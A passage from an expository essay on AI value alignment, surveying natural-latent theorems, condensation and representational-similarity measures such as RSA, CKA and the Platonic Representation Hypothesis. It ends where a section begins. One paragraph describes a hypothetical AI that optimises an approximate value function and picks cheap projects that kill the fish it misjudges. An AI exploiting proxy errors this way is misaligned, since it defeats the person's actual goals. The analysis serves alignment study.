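The first term on the right is the mediation error of M, and the other two are the redundancy errors of L. If living fish and clear water go together 90% of the time, as in the weighting that gave a correlation of 0.8, the mediation error of "clear or murky" is 0.47 bits and the redundancy errors of "alive or dead" are zero. The bound is then 0.47 bits, exactly the AI's uncertainty about the fish when it knows only the state of the water.

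### Coins and gases

Wentworth and Lorell illustrate the approximate theorem with a coin whose bias is unknown and equally likely to be anything from 0 to 1. The coin is flipped in two batches of 1,000, and the median of each batch is recorded. If heads count as 1 and tails as 0, the median shows which side came up more often. The bias satisfies mediation exactly, since flips of a coin with a known bias are independent. The median of the first batch satisfies redundancy approximately. If the second batch has 700 heads, heads almost certainly led in the first batch too, but this is much less certain if the second batch has 505.

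Averaged over all possible second batches, the remaining uncertainty is 0.058 bits. A rough check gives a similar figure. A thousand flips locate the bias to within about 0.03, so there is serious doubt only for the 6% of possible biases within 0.03 of one half, and that doubt is at most 1 bit. Wentworth and Lorell count this redundancy error once for each batch and conclude that the bias determines the median to within about 0.12 bits. They leave improving this to 0.058 bits as an exercise, which is possible because the first batch determines its own median exactly.

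The exact bias is harder to recover than the median. Doubling the number of flips narrows an estimate of the bias by a factor of √2, so the second batch adds about half a bit of information, however long the batches are. This hardly matters if small differences in the bias are unimportant, but it shows that redundancy is easier to achieve for a coarse category than for a precise quantity.

Temperature is the standard physical example. In a container of gas at equilibrium, any reasonably large chunk gives almost the same temperature measurement, so the information is redundant. Once the temperature is known, the detailed motions of molecules in chunks that are far enough apart are almost independent, because chaotic collisions destroy the other connections between them. An AI that predicted the chunks as well as we do, and whose latent variables explained everything the chunks had in common,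 would therefore have to represent something from which we could calculate the temperature.

### From concepts to preferences

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem extends easily to utility functions, though they don't discuss them. Suppose the person's utility U depends only on a natural latent L, and L = g(M), where M is the AI's latent variable. The AI can then calculate the person's utility in each of its own states as U(g(M)). Unlike de Blanc's method, the theorem guarantees an exact map. A modeller could then apply the exact test for a shared list to the values of M.

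In the approximate case, the AI has to guess L. A footnote in *(Approximately) Deterministic Natural Latents* leaves open whether low entropy implies that some guess is right with high probability. An inequality that Martin Hellman and Josef Raviv proved in 1970 shows that it does, at least for a variable with separate values. The best guess is wrong with a probability of at most half the remaining entropy in bits. With 0.12 bits left, the AI guesses wrongly at most 6% of the time. If the person's utilities run from 0 to 10, the expected error is at most 0.6. (For the coin, a normal approximation suggests that the best guess is wrong only about 1.3% of the time.)

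This average holds only for cases drawn from the distribution that both agents started with. Suppose an AI chooses the cheapest project that it believes will keep the fish alive, but 3% of all projects would kill the fish although the AI believes they won't. If those projects avoid the cost of protecting the fish, they will be among the cheapest, and the AI will choose one of them almost every time, so the expected error will be close to 10. More generally, if the AI's choices make misjudged cases up to *K* times as common, the bound of 0.6 becomes 0.6*K*, which guarantees nothing once *K* reaches 17. The bound for the EPIC distance has the same weakness.

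In *The Pointers Problem: Clarifications/Variations*, a sequel to Wentworth's post, Abram Demski treats it as background to the whole subject that an approximate value function is almost never good enough. He maintains that optimising one is safe only if it is very close to the true value function.

### Agreeing on predictions and on parts

The theorem assumes that the two agents make the same predictions, but they need to agree only about X₁ and X₂. It can therefore apply even when an AI predicts other things better than the person it is helping, which is usually why people want an AI's help. For example, the person and the AI could make the same predictions about fish in two water samples while the AI knew far more about the chemistry.

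It is a bigger problem when the agents' models agree only approximately, which *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* acknowledges as a weakness in the theory. Suppose two cameras at the river each record a billion bits of random noise. The person assumes that the recordings are unrelated, while the AI allows a one-in-a-million chance that both came from the same camera. Hardly any test would reveal the difference between these models. But in the AI's model the recordings share about 1,000 bits on average, a millionth of a billion. A latent variable that leaves out this shared information therefore has a mediation error of about 1,000 bits in the AI's model and zero in the person's.

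The damage seems limited for simple preferences. A yes-or-no concept such as "fish alive" carries at most one bit of information, so the one-in-a-million possibility raises its redundancy error by at most about 0.00002 bits. The concept therefore remains almost fully determined by any latent variable that satisfies mediation in the AI's own model. This no longer holds if the AI discovers that the rare case is the actual one, or brings it about, because that case then makes up the whole distribution.

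*A robust natural latent over a mixed distribution is natural* offers a partial repair. It considers a forecaster who takes a weighted average of several models of share prices. If "market conditions" are an approximate natural latent for the average, and remain so however the weights change, then they are an approximate natural latent for each model. If one model produced random prices, market conditions would stop being a natural latent as that model's weight increased. The forecaster could use this as a test, but only on models already in the average.

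The agents must also divide the observables into the same parts, because different divisions can produce different natural latents. Two samples from the same week both show whether the fish are alive that week. Two samples taken ten years apart don't, but both might show what the riverbed is made of. Wentworth and Lorell describe a similar case, in which a system changes until only a slowly changing component of its original state is left, and that component is a natural latent between the early and late states. The number of parts also matters. A single roll of a die shows little about the die's bias, so they recommend dividing 1,000 rolls into two batches of 500.

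### When a natural latent exists

Many observables have no natural latent. An exact one exists between two parts if and only if the parts are independent given some quantity that can be calculated from either part alone. Real data rarely meet this condition exactly.

A *stochastic* natural latent meets a weaker form of redundancy, in which the second part adds no information about the latent beyond what the first provides, even if some uncertainty remains. Stochastic latents are easier to look for. According to *(∃ Stochastic Natural Latent) Implies (∃ Deterministic Natural Latent)* (2025), a researcher can search a dataset for three variables, each of which makes the other two independent. The translation theorem, however, needs a *deterministic* latent, whose value can be determined from either part alone. Wentworth and Lorell thought they had proved that the existence of a stochastic latent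 always implies the existence of a deterministic one, but Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood found a flaw in the proof. *Small Steps Towards Proving Stochastic → Deterministic Natural Latent* reports counterexamples in which one step of the proof produced unlimited error, and suggests that an automated theorem prover might settle the question within a year or two.

That is roughly what happened. After a month of work with language models, Lorell proved the result in August 2026 and published it in *Redux*, with a proof that the Lean proof checker has verified. For any two parts with finitely many values, and any latent variable V, there is a deterministic latent Γ such that

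I(X₁; X₂ | Γ) + H(Γ | X₁) + H(Γ | X₂) ≤ C · [I(X₁; X₂ | V) + I(V; X₁ | X₂) + I(V; X₂ | X₁)]

Lorell's constant C was 1,771, and contributors later reduced it to 96. One of them also proved a version for any number of parts.

The size of the constant matters in practice. If the three stochastic errors add up to 0.001 bits, a constant of 1,771 guarantees only that the deterministic errors are below 1.8 bits, which is no help with a yes-or-no concept because it carries at most 1 bit. With a constant of 96, the limit is 0.096 bits, so an AI with an exact mediator could guess the concept correctly at least 95% of the time. Lorell's numerical tests suggest that the best possible constant is about 2.

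A stricter version of the result is false. It would have required Γ's mediation error to be no greater than V's, with a limit on its redundancy error alone. Anthropic's model Claude Opus 5 found a counterexample in which X₁ is a fair coin toss and X₂ is a copy that is sometimes wrong. V equals X₁ with probability *λ* and is otherwise blank. Any deterministic latent with a mediation error no greater than V's has at least 1/*λ* times V's redundancy error, which is at least 100 times when *λ* is 1%. Allowing Γ a slightly larger fixed mediation error removes the problem in this example.

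### Fairness, honesty and chairs

Most of what people value is very different from gas and coins. *A Test Suite for Concepts* (2026) objects that Wentworth and Lorell's examples are things like gases, dogs, teacups and trees, and very rarely friendship, loyalty, beauty or goodness. It proposes testing the theory on a standard list of concepts, ranging from balls and oranges to monogamy and consciousness.

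The comments on that post include some harder cases. Chairs range from stools to aeroplane seats, and one commenter worries that they have nothing in common except that one person can sit on them. Another asks whether honesty would mean anything to a superintelligent AI. People who set ant traps deceive the ants, but we don't call them dishonest, because we don't think of ants as something we communicate with. An AI might see people the same way. A third commenter points out that "honest" contains a judgement that the behaviour is good, which may be why we hesitate to call a wartime ambush dishonest.

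Fairness has the same difficulty. When two children divide some juice, one child's complaints and a watching adult's remarks may both reveal whether people consider the split fair. "What people call fair" could then be a natural latent over these observables, and an AI that predicts human conversation well would have to represent something that determines it. But someone who cares about fairness usually wants the split to *be* fair, even if everyone present has been misled about the amounts. It is unclear whether fairness in this sense is redundantly encoded anywhere. The theorem could easily provide a translation of people's estimates of fairness but not of fairness itself, which is how the AI with the pictures went wrong.

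### The natural abstraction hypothesis

The theorem doesn't establish how common natural latents are. Wentworth's *natural abstraction hypothesis* is the broader conjecture that most human concepts are natural latents. *The Pragmascope Idea* divides it into three claims: that distant parts of the world influence one another mostly through summaries that contain few numbers, that many kinds of mind come to use those summaries, and that the summaries match concepts people recognise. In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth argues that something like the first claim must often be true for science to work as it does.

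The theorem gives some support to the second claim. A natural latent contains no more information than needed to explain what the parts share, and it includes everything that can be recovered from each part. Wentworth and Lorell therefore expect it to appear in systems that have limited capacity or must keep working when some of their inputs fail. Trained networks plausibly face both pressures, but the argument is informal.

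A commenter on *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis* thinks the strong form of the hypothesis is probably false, because languages, cultures and academic fields have different abstractions even though human brains are far more alike than a human brain and an AI are likely to be. A commenter on *A Test Suite for Concepts* says that dogs tend to sort objects more by size and texture, while people rely more on shape. These differences are consistent with the theorem, which applies only where agents make the same predictions and a natural latent exists, but they suggest that many everyday concepts don't meet those conditions.

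In measurements, different neural networks often seem to form similar concepts. But most of these networks learned from text and photographs made by people, which already reflect human interests and scales. Their convergence is weak evidence about a system that learned mainly from, say, satellite data or microbial genomes. Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that some latents are natural over much larger regions of the world than others, and that agents that need to communicate will tend to settle on those. That may be right, but a person's values can also depend on something small and local.

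Other critics have objected to the mathematics. An earlier theorem of Wentworth's held only for an infinite collection of variables, so they argued that it could not explain a concept such as "window", because there are only finitely many windows. The 2025 theorem avoids this problem because it works with two observables and quantifies the error. It does not resolve the related objection that the hard step is showing that a compact summary exists. Conserved energy provides one for a box of gas, but nobody has found an equivalent argument for windows.

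Lawrence Chan, Leon Lang and Erik Jenner published a long critique in March 2023. Wentworth replied under the heading *Results don't discuss encoding/representation of abstractions*, accepting parts of the criticism and explaining that the work aimed more at finding the right ideas quickly than at making them defensible. The objection in that heading still applies to the newer theorem, which guarantees that a function from M to L exists but not that it is simple or that anyone can find it. The proof allows an AI to use the raw contents of a water sample as its latent variable. Such an AI has all the information needed to decide whether the fish are alive, but we wouldn't ordinarily say it has the concept of a living fish.

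### Condensation

Some concepts apply to only part of the world. Suppose water samples are taken at three sites along a river. All three samples show whether the fish are alive, but only the two downstream samples show whether an old mine is leaking into the river. No natural latent exists over all three samples, because a latent that left out the leak would not explain why the downstream samples resemble each other, and one that included it could not be recovered from the upstream sample.

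Sam Eisenstat's theory of *condensation* (2025) allows for this by giving every group of observables its own latent variable. *Condensation* describes the theory's aims as similar to those of natural latents. According to *Elementary condensation*, the theory's main claim is roughly that a set of data has a right set of concepts, and that any two agents who divide the data well enough will agree on them.

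Gillen and Chiang (2026), in *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents*, explain how to score a division under the theory. The score for any group of observables is the total entropy of the latent variables that contribute to at least one member of the group, counting only the entropy each has left once the broader latent variables above it are known. This score is never less than the entropy of the observables in the group. If the two are equal for every group, the condensation is perfect.

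A model with one large latent variable behind all three river samples would score badly on the upstream sample, because the total would include the leak, which has no effect there. Gillen and Chiang's own example has 36 points on a plane, arranged in four clusters that form two pairs. A model that generates every point from one long list of random numbers scores well only on all 36 points together. A model with separate latent variables for the pairs, the clusters and their common shape scores nearly as well as possible on most groups.

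In a perfect condensation, each latent variable can be recovered from any single observable to which it contributes. Two agents with perfect condensations can have different latent variables, but each variable, taken together with the broader ones above it, contains the same information for both agents. At the river, one agent might record whether the mine is leaking. Another might record whether exactly one of the statements "the mine is leaking" and "the fish are alive" is true. Neither variable determines the other, but either agent can work out the other's variable from its own if it also knows whether the fish are alive. If a person's utility depended on the leak, an AI that recorded the second variable could still calculate that utility, but only by combining two of its concepts.

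Gillen and Chiang show that any natural latent can be turned into a condensation with at most twice the error, and that the agreement result for natural latents is a special case of Eisenstat's. Eisenstat also proved an approximate version, in which information may leak into neighbouring concepts and the second agent may need a wider set of latent variables to recover the first agent's. *Research directions in condensation* calls this the objectivity theorem.

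Like natural latents, condensation depends on how the agents divide their observables. *Condensation and relevance* (2026) shows this for a version of the theory that measures the length of descriptions instead of entropy. Recording one flip takes a whole bit even if the coin lands heads 99.999% of the time, so a latent variable for the coin's bias is of no use in this version. Grouping several flips into each observable solves the problem, but then the agents' concepts depend on how they group the flips.

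### Concepts as short descriptions

Hu (2025), in *Dialectics for Artificial Intelligence*, dispenses with shared probabilities and treats a concept as a part of an agent's recorded experience. The theory uses *Kolmogorov complexity*, written K(*x*), which is the length of the shortest computer program that outputs *x*. Suppose the experience *I* is a video of a cat, *A* is the cat and *B* is everything else. Hu calls the three a *determination* if any two of them are enough to reconstruct the third, apart from a small logarithmic allowance. The *excess information* of the split is

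K(*A*) + K(*B*) − K(*I*)

A split that put the front of the cat in one part and the back in the other would have a large excess, because both parts would contain much the same information about its fur and movements. Hu proposes finding splits by competition, in which a disputed piece of the experience goes to whichever part gives the shorter description of it.

Hu's account is most useful for understanding communication. A person can point out the cat in a video by outlining it in the first frame, rather than marking every pixel, if the viewer can follow the cat from there. Hu calls such hints *grounds* and proves that the grounds for the two parts of a split must have a combined length of at least about the split's excess information. For example, 50 bits of grounds can't identify a split with an excess of 1,000 bits. By the same result, if people can learn what guacamole is from a handful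 of examples, the division between guacamole and everything else must have a low excess.

Two agents may still arrive at different concepts. Hu shows that the number of splits with an excess of at most *L* bits is at most about 2^*L* times a factor that depends on the complexity of the experience. For 20 bits, that still allows more than a million splits. One of them puts the whole experience in *A* and leaves *B* empty, which has almost no excess but is useless. Agents also can't compute Kolmogorov complexity exactly, so they would have to use substitutes, such as the probabilities that a language model assigns to a text, and different substitutes may favour different splits.

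The two agents also need similar experiences and an agreed procedure for extending a hint. Hu notes that a single dictionary entry can teach an English speaker the Chinese word for "horse", while people who had never encountered horses would need a long description of their anatomy and behaviour. Similarly, if an AI had only ever measured the clarity of the river, the person would have to supply most of the concept of fish, or give the AI sensors that respond to them.

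## Measuring whether two systems represent the world alike

The theory of natural latents gives conditions under which one agent's concept must have a counterpart in another agent's model. To find out whether actual systems have similar concepts, researchers compare their *representations*. A representation is the internal encoding, usually a vector of numbers, that a mind or network gives to an input. One network might encode a photograph of the river as 768 numbers and another as 4,096, and the first numbers in the two lists have no particular connection. Even if two networks have the same design, their first numbers have no particular connection if training started from different random numbers.

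Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues (2019), in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited*, avoid the problem by measuring how similar every pair of items is within each network, then checking whether the two sets of similarities match. Psychologists and neuroscientists already used this approach. Muttenthaler, Sucholutsky and colleagues (2023), in *Getting Aligned on Representational Alignment*, cite a 1970 version by Roger Shepard and Susan Chipman, and complain that cognitive science, neuroscience and machine learning keep duplicating one another's work on the subject.

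### Four photographs, three scores

Suppose four photographs show the river in each of its four conditions. The person and the AI have both learned to tell the photographs apart, but fish still matter more in the person's encoding and water in the AI's. The person encodes each photograph as two numbers: 1.5 or −1.5 for living or dead fish, and 0.5 or −0.5 for clear or murky water. The AI uses 0.5 and −0.5 for the fish, and 1.5 and −1.5 for the water. The six distances between photographs are then:

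| Photographs that differ in | Pairs | Person's distance | AI's distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| water only | 2 | 1 | 3 |
| fish only | 2 | 3 | 1 |
| both | 2 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

*Representational similarity analysis*, or RSA, correlates the two lists of distances:

RSA = correlation of d_A(*i*, *j*) with d_B(*i*, *j*) over all pairs of items *i* and *j*

Researchers often correlate the ranks of the distances instead of the distances themselves, which ignores any change that keeps the distances in the same order. The rank correlation here is 0.5, because the agents disagree about whether fish or water makes the bigger difference but agree that photographs differing in both are furthest apart. RSA needs only distances, so Nili, Wingfield and colleagues (2014), in *A Toolbox for Representational Similarity Analysis*, recommend it for comparing brains with computer models, one species with another,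 or brain activity with behaviour.

*Centered kernel alignment*, or CKA, compares dot products. The dot product of two vectors is the sum of the products of their matching entries, and is large when the vectors point the same way. Let *Kᵢⱼ* be the dot product of the person's vectors for items *i* and *j* after subtracting the average vector from each, and *Lᵢⱼ* the same for the AI. Then

CKA = Σ *Kᵢⱼ* · *Lᵢⱼ* / √(Σ *Kᵢⱼ*² · Σ *Lᵢⱼ*²)

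where the sums cover all pairs, including each item with itself. For two photographs that differ only in the water, *K* is 2.25 − 0.25 = 2 and *L* is 0.25 − 2.25 = −2. Adding up all sixteen products gives 18, and the bottom of the fraction is 82, so CKA is 0.22. It ignores rotations, reflections, shifts and uniform enlargement. If each representation is a single number, CKA is the square of the ordinary correlation, so it is the same whether the two numbers rise together or in opposite directions.

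*Mutual nearest-neighbour overlap* is the average share of each item's *k* nearest neighbours that the two systems have in common:

mKNN = (1/*n*) · Σ |N_A(*i*) ∩ N_B(*i*)| / *k*

With *k* = 1, the person's nearest neighbour to each photograph is the one with the same fish and different water, and the AI's is the one with the same water and different fish, so the overlap is 0. This measure depends only on which items are among the *k* closest.

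Kornblith and colleagues consider scores that also ignore unequal stretching and every other invertible linear transformation. The two encodings of the four photographs would get a perfect score, because multiplying the AI's fish number by 3 and dividing its water number by 3 gives the person's encoding. They reject these scores because the relative size of different directions carries information that is consistent across networks. They also prove that when a network uses at least as many numbers per item as there are items, such a score is generally the same whatever the network has learned.

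However, a network's next layer can undo any such stretching, so two networks can behave identically and still have a low CKA. Shi, Han and colleagues (2026), in *From Plato to Aristotle*, prove that this happens in a linear autoencoder, a simple network that compresses its input and reconstructs it. Two training runs on the same data end with a CKA below 1. More data does not help, but a standard penalty on large weights does.

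The measures also differ in strictness. Suppose one system places three items on a line at 0, 1 and 3, while another places them at 0, 1 and 10. The distances are in the same order in both systems, so the neighbours match and rank-based RSA is 1, but CKA is 0.94. Shi and colleagues show that two networks can differ in this way just because their training objectives differ. Systems that agree on all distances also agree on their order, and systems that agree on the order also agree on neighbours, but neither implication holds in reverse.

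### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) used these measures in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* to support their proposal that neural networks with different objectives, data and types of input are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's allegory of prisoners who see only shadows on the wall of a cave. The shadows correspond to training data, and the hypothesis is that larger models recover more of the reality that produces the data.

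Huh and colleagues compared 78 vision models and found that those that solved more of a standard set of visual tasks had more similar representations. They then gave images from Wikipedia to vision models and the images' captions to language models, and measured how much each item's neighbours overlapped between the two. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more its neighbours matched those of the vision models. However, the overlap reached only 0.16 out of a possible 1, and Huh and colleagues left open whether the remaining gap was noise or a major difference.

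They offer three reasons to expect convergence. Fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, larger models are more likely to find the best representation, and deep networks favour simple solutions. They also prove convergence in an idealised world. There, a network learns to tell whether two observations *a* and *b* occurred close together in time, and the best dot product for this purpose is, apart from a constant,

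log [P(*a*, *b*) / (P(*a*) · P(*b*))]

If two events occur together four times as often as chance would predict, their similarity is log 4. Suppose every event produces exactly one picture and one sentence, and each picture or sentence could come from only one event. Pictures then occur together exactly as often as the matching sentences do, so a network trained on pictures and one trained on sentences learn the same similarities. Colours are a rough real example. Arranging them by how often they occur together gives much the same result for images as for text, and that arrangement resembles the one people perceive.

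The one-to-one assumption fails for the river AI if its sensors measure only clarity, because living and dead fish produce the same reading. Huh and colleagues accept that two models cannot converge if they receive fundamentally different information. When a reviewer asked how an image could convey "I believe in the freedom of speech", they agreed that abstract concepts require a more nuanced version of the hypothesis.

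### Correcting for chance

A raw score can mislead because some measures average above zero even when the four photographs are paired at random. Over all possible pairings, the average is 0 for RSA, 0.33 for neighbour overlap and 0.41 for CKA. The actual CKA of 0.22 is therefore below the chance average, even though it is above zero.

*Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (Gröger, Wen and Brbić, 2026) shows that this problem distorts comparisons between small and large models. The chance level of CKA rises with the number of dimensions in a representation relative to the number of items. Larger models tend to use more dimensions, so they get higher CKA scores even when their representations are unrelated. The chance level of neighbour overlap is *k*/(*n* − 1) for *k* neighbours among *n* items, regardless of the number of dimensions. For ten neighbours among 1,024 items, that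 is about 0.01.

Depth can also inflate similarity scores. Researchers rarely know which layer of one network corresponds to which layer of another, so they compare every pair and report the highest score. Two 12-layer networks have 144 pairs that could match by chance, while two 40-layer networks have 1,600. In simulations with random, unrelated layers, Gröger and colleagues found that the highest CKA rose steadily as they added layers.

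Their correction shuffles the items. If the captions no longer belong to their pictures, any remaining similarity must be due to chance. They shuffle many times, each time repeating the entire search for the best pair of layers, and find the threshold *τ* that a shuffled score exceeds only about 5% of the time. The corrected score is

max((*s* − *τ*) / (1 − *τ*), 0)

for measures whose maximum is 1. A raw score *s* of 0.6 with a threshold of 0.5 becomes 0.2, a score below the threshold becomes 0, and a perfect score remains 1.

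Gröger and colleagues applied this to 1,024 captioned Wikipedia images, using language models from the BLOOM, OpenLLaMA and LLaMA families and five families of vision models, which made 204 pairs. The correction lowered the correlation between CKA and the language model's capability from 0.86 to 0.45. For Procrustes distance, another global measure, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39, while for neighbour overlap it stayed near 0.85. A version of CKA that responds only to short distances showed no agreement after correction, which suggests that the models place the same items close together but at different distances. Gröger and colleagues therefore propose an "Aristotelian" hypothesis, that networks converge on shared local neighbourhoods. They found the same pattern between video models and language models.

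The case against global convergence is weaker than the case for local convergence, partly because a trend of 0.45 is still positive. Shi and colleagues also object that correcting the *highest* score over all layers can reverse a trend. The threshold depends mainly on the layers with the most effective dimensions, which need not be the layers that match best. Suppose a small model has a raw score of 0.5 and a threshold of 0.2, while a large model has a raw score of 0.6 and a threshold of 0.45. The corrected scores are 0.38 and 0.27, so the large model looks less aligned after correction. In the LLaMA-1 family, the correction turned an upward trend of 0.68 into a downward one of −0.85. When Shi and colleagues fixed the layer in advance, at the middle or the end of the network, the correction did not change the trend's direction. They conclude that global convergence remains an open question.

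Shuffling also cannot remove similarity that comes from a shared design. *Convergence Without Understanding* (2026) reports an average CKA of 0.864 between language models with random weights and 0.612 between trained ones. Training made these models less alike, so much of a high score between two language models may come from their shared architecture and input. This explanation works less well when pictures are compared with captions, because the inputs differ.

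### Which items are close, and how close

Neighbour overlap is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. Either difference could explain the contrast that Gröger and colleagues found. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) separates the two with a global measure that ignores exact distances. For each system, the measure joins all the items in a *minimum spanning tree*, the set of links that connects them all with the smallest total length. A tree for 1,024 items has 1,023 links, and the score is the share of links that appear in both systems' trees.

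They tested 12 language models and 17 vision models, again making 204 pairs, on the same 1,024 images and captions and with the same kind of correction. All 204 pairs agreed more than chance would predict, both on neighbours and on the links of the tree. The two scores had a rank correlation of 0.968 across the pairs, and both generally increased with model size.

You and colleagues then counted each shared neighbour or link only to the extent that the two systems also agreed on its length. After putting both sets of distances on a common scale, they gave it the weight

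exp(−|log *d_A* − log *d_B*| / *τ*)

where *τ* now sets the tolerance. The table gives the share of the original score that remained at three tolerances, along with the weight of a link whose lengths differ by 10%.

| Tolerance *τ* | Weight at a 10% difference | Neighbour score remaining | Tree score remaining |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 85.6% | 83.0% |
| 0.1 | 0.39 | 39.2% | 34.9% |
| 0.01 | 0.00007 | 5.8% | 5.5% |

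The scores had to fall as the tolerance tightened, and a tolerance of 0.01 is very demanding. The increase with model size also flattened at both scales, which is better evidence against convergence on distances than the lower scores are. At the strictest tolerance, 0.0001, 89.7% of pairs still agreed more than expected by chance on neighbours, and 40.2% did on the tree. You and colleagues found the same pattern in 143 further pairs, using video and text.

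The claim about global structure is less secure. The link from each item to its nearest neighbour always belongs to the tree, because replacing it with a longer link would make the tree longer. Shi and colleagues calculate that about 88% of the links shared by the vision and language models are of this kind. The tree score therefore mostly measures the same thing as neighbour overlap with *k* = 1, which would explain why the two measures are so closely correlated. The models share more of the other links than expected by chance, but Shi and colleagues did not establish that this overlap increases with model size.

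Even the agreement on neighbours may be coarse. Among only 1,024 pictures, the nearest neighbour of a red sports car may be any other vehicle, because nothing closer is available. With millions of pictures, a vision model might find a car in the same pose while a language model finds a caption about the same make. Koepke, Zverev and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Back into Plato's Cave* by enlarging the collection. With *k* = 10, the overlap between a vision model and a language model fell from 0.135 among 1,024 items to 0.008 among 15 million. Two vision models, or two language models, still scored between 0.35 and 0.62 in the larger collections.

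When Koepke and colleagues let *k* grow to 1% of the collection, the overlap between vision and language held steady. Shi and colleagues point out that ten neighbours among millions cover a much shorter distance than ten among a thousand, so at least part of the fall in overlap reflects a stricter test. But both results suggest that vision and language models share broad categories and arrange the details differently. Longer captions increased the overlap only up to about 100 to 250 words. Huh and colleagues reported that more capable language models matched vision models more closely, but this rise did not continue among recent language models when capability was measured by tests of reasoning and knowledge.

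Broad categories may be enough for some preferences. If a person wants fish, an AI that shares the category "fish" can rank that outcome too, even if the two group the species differently. If the person wants one particular trout to survive, the two need to agree on much finer categories.

A similarity score alone cannot settle what a representation is about. Suppose every photograph shows either living fish in clear water or dead fish in murky water. A person who encodes only whether the fish are alive and an AI that encodes only whether the water is clear would have a CKA of 1. Philosophers have a related puzzle, the *disjunction problem*, which is to explain why a mental state that occurs in the presence of either of two things represents one of them and not "one or the other". *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) argues that measures based on covariance cannot solve this problem,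 and suggests analysing what a system uses its representations to do.

### Comparing people with machines

Researchers cannot read a person's representation directly, so they usually infer it from judgements of similarity. *A Flexible Method for Behaviorally Measuring Alignment Between Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Ogg, Bose and colleagues, 2024) used ratings of how closely pairs of words, such as "apple" and "hand", are related. Eight people had rated all 2,211 pairs of 67 words. The researchers asked language models for the same kind of ratings, treated the ratings as distances and applied RSA. The method works on any model that answers questions, even if a company keeps the model's internal encodings private.

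GPT-4o came closest to the average of the human ratings, but every model agreed only moderately with any individual person, and none reproduced the variation between people. This matters when comparing one person with an AI, because averaging removes whatever is specific to that person's categories.

The most thorough study of what makes a language model's concepts resemble people's is by Studdiford, Rogers and colleagues (2025), in *Uncovering the Computational Ingredients of Human-Like Representations in Large Language Models*. They asked 77 open models which of two objects was more similar to a third, for 128 objects such as lions, banjos and cars. From 35,000 answers per model they calculated a map on which similar objects lie close together. They compared it with a map based on 4.7 million choices by 12,340 people, who had picked the odd one out of three. After rotating, shifting and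 scaling the model's map to fit the human one as well as possible, the score was

*R*² = 1 − (remaining squared error) / (squared variation in the human map)

Instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow requests, was the strongest predictor of a human-like map. Larger models also scored higher (*r* = 0.45), but size had no significant effect once the researchers adjusted for other features, such as layer width. Training on images as well as text didn't help, and predicted slightly lower scores after the same adjustment. However, the sample included few multimodal models, and all of these results are correlations. General ability didn't guarantee a good match either, since several open models scored higher than the much more capable GPT-5.4.

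Concrete objects and typical members of their category matched the human map better, and words with several meanings matched it worse. Instruction tuning and wider layers also predicted better scores on a second set of 213 emotion words, but this doesn't show that the models understand emotions as people do.

### Abstract words

In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 language models what came to mind for abstract words and compared the answers with those people had given in two earlier experiments. They sorted the answers into four types, which in the first experiment were sensation and movement, emotion and internal states, social matters, and associations with other words. For example, a person might connect "art" with a colourful painting, a feeling of awe or the word "creativity". For each type, the researchers correlated its frequency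 across the words in the models' answers with its frequency in people's answers, then averaged the four correlations.

| Task | Words | Best model | Human ceiling |
|---|---|---|---|
| List four properties | 293 | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| List five properties | 236 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| Rate words on 14 given dimensions | 751 | 0.76 | 0.89 |

The human ceiling is the expected correlation between two separate groups of people, so two individuals would probably agree less. Even so, the gap in the listing tasks is very large. The models relied too heavily on word associations and mentioned emotions and internal states too rarely. They resembled one another more than they resembled people, even though they came from different companies. Larger models were not reliably closer to people.

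When Chlapanis and colleagues instead asked models to rate how strongly a word relates to emotion, morality or colour, the best model came close to the human ceiling, and larger models did better. The models apparently have much of the relevant information but don't use it as people do when they answer freely. A language model might treat "list some properties" as a request for dictionary-style answers, and the listing tasks would then exaggerate the difference in concepts. Newer models have since replaced those tested, which included Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.4. But larger models did no better on the listing tasks, so there is little reason to expect that newer ones will close the gap on their own.

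In *Human-AI Perceptual Alignment by Playing Hues and Cues*, a study based on a board game, Alabau-Bosque, Vila-Tomás and colleagues (2026) found a similar divide using colours. They showed people a board of 480 colours and asked which one best matched a word. They compared answers from 325 people on 100 words with the choices of 162 models that link images to text. To see how much disagreement was normal, they also measured how far each person's choice was from everyone else's.

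The models matched people well on foods and plants, even reproducing the idealised colours in which people remember familiar objects. They did much worse on abstract and subjective words and on popular culture, and often defaulted to blue. Models with carefully selected training data made fewer severe errors than those trained on huge unfiltered collections. Some human associations were cultural conventions. Most of the Spanish speakers chose yellow for "tractor" because of a popular song about a yellow tractor, although real tractors are more often red or green. Since most participants were young Spanish speakers, a model that answers "green" may differ from them no more than someone from another country would.

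Conventions of this kind matter more for words like "fair" and "honest" than for words like "tractor". People state many of their most important preferences in words whose meaning depends on feelings, social relationships and shared customs, and the models in both studies differed most from people on these words. Disagreements over concrete words are also easier to detect. A biologist can check whether a person and an AI mean different things by "living fish" by showing them a fish and asking. But if they disagree about whether a division of juice is fair, a photograph won't show whether they have different concepts of fairness or the same concept and different values.

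An average over many items could easily hide the problem. If two systems agreed perfectly on the neighbours of 1,023 concepts and completely disagreed on those of "fairness", their overlap with *k* = 10 would typically still be above 0.99. Tests that pair images with captions are even less likely to reveal the problem, because they mostly contain things people can photograph. We cannot tell whether a high score implies agreement in preferences if the score hardly covers the concepts people use to state their values.

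## What a similarity score says about preferences

A similarity score would compare only how two agents encode outcomes, even if it covered every concept people use to state their values. Preferences also depend on how each agent turns its encoding into a ranking. Two agents can therefore encode outcomes the same way but rank them in opposite orders, or have almost nothing in common in their encodings and still agree on the ranking.

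### Two counterexamples

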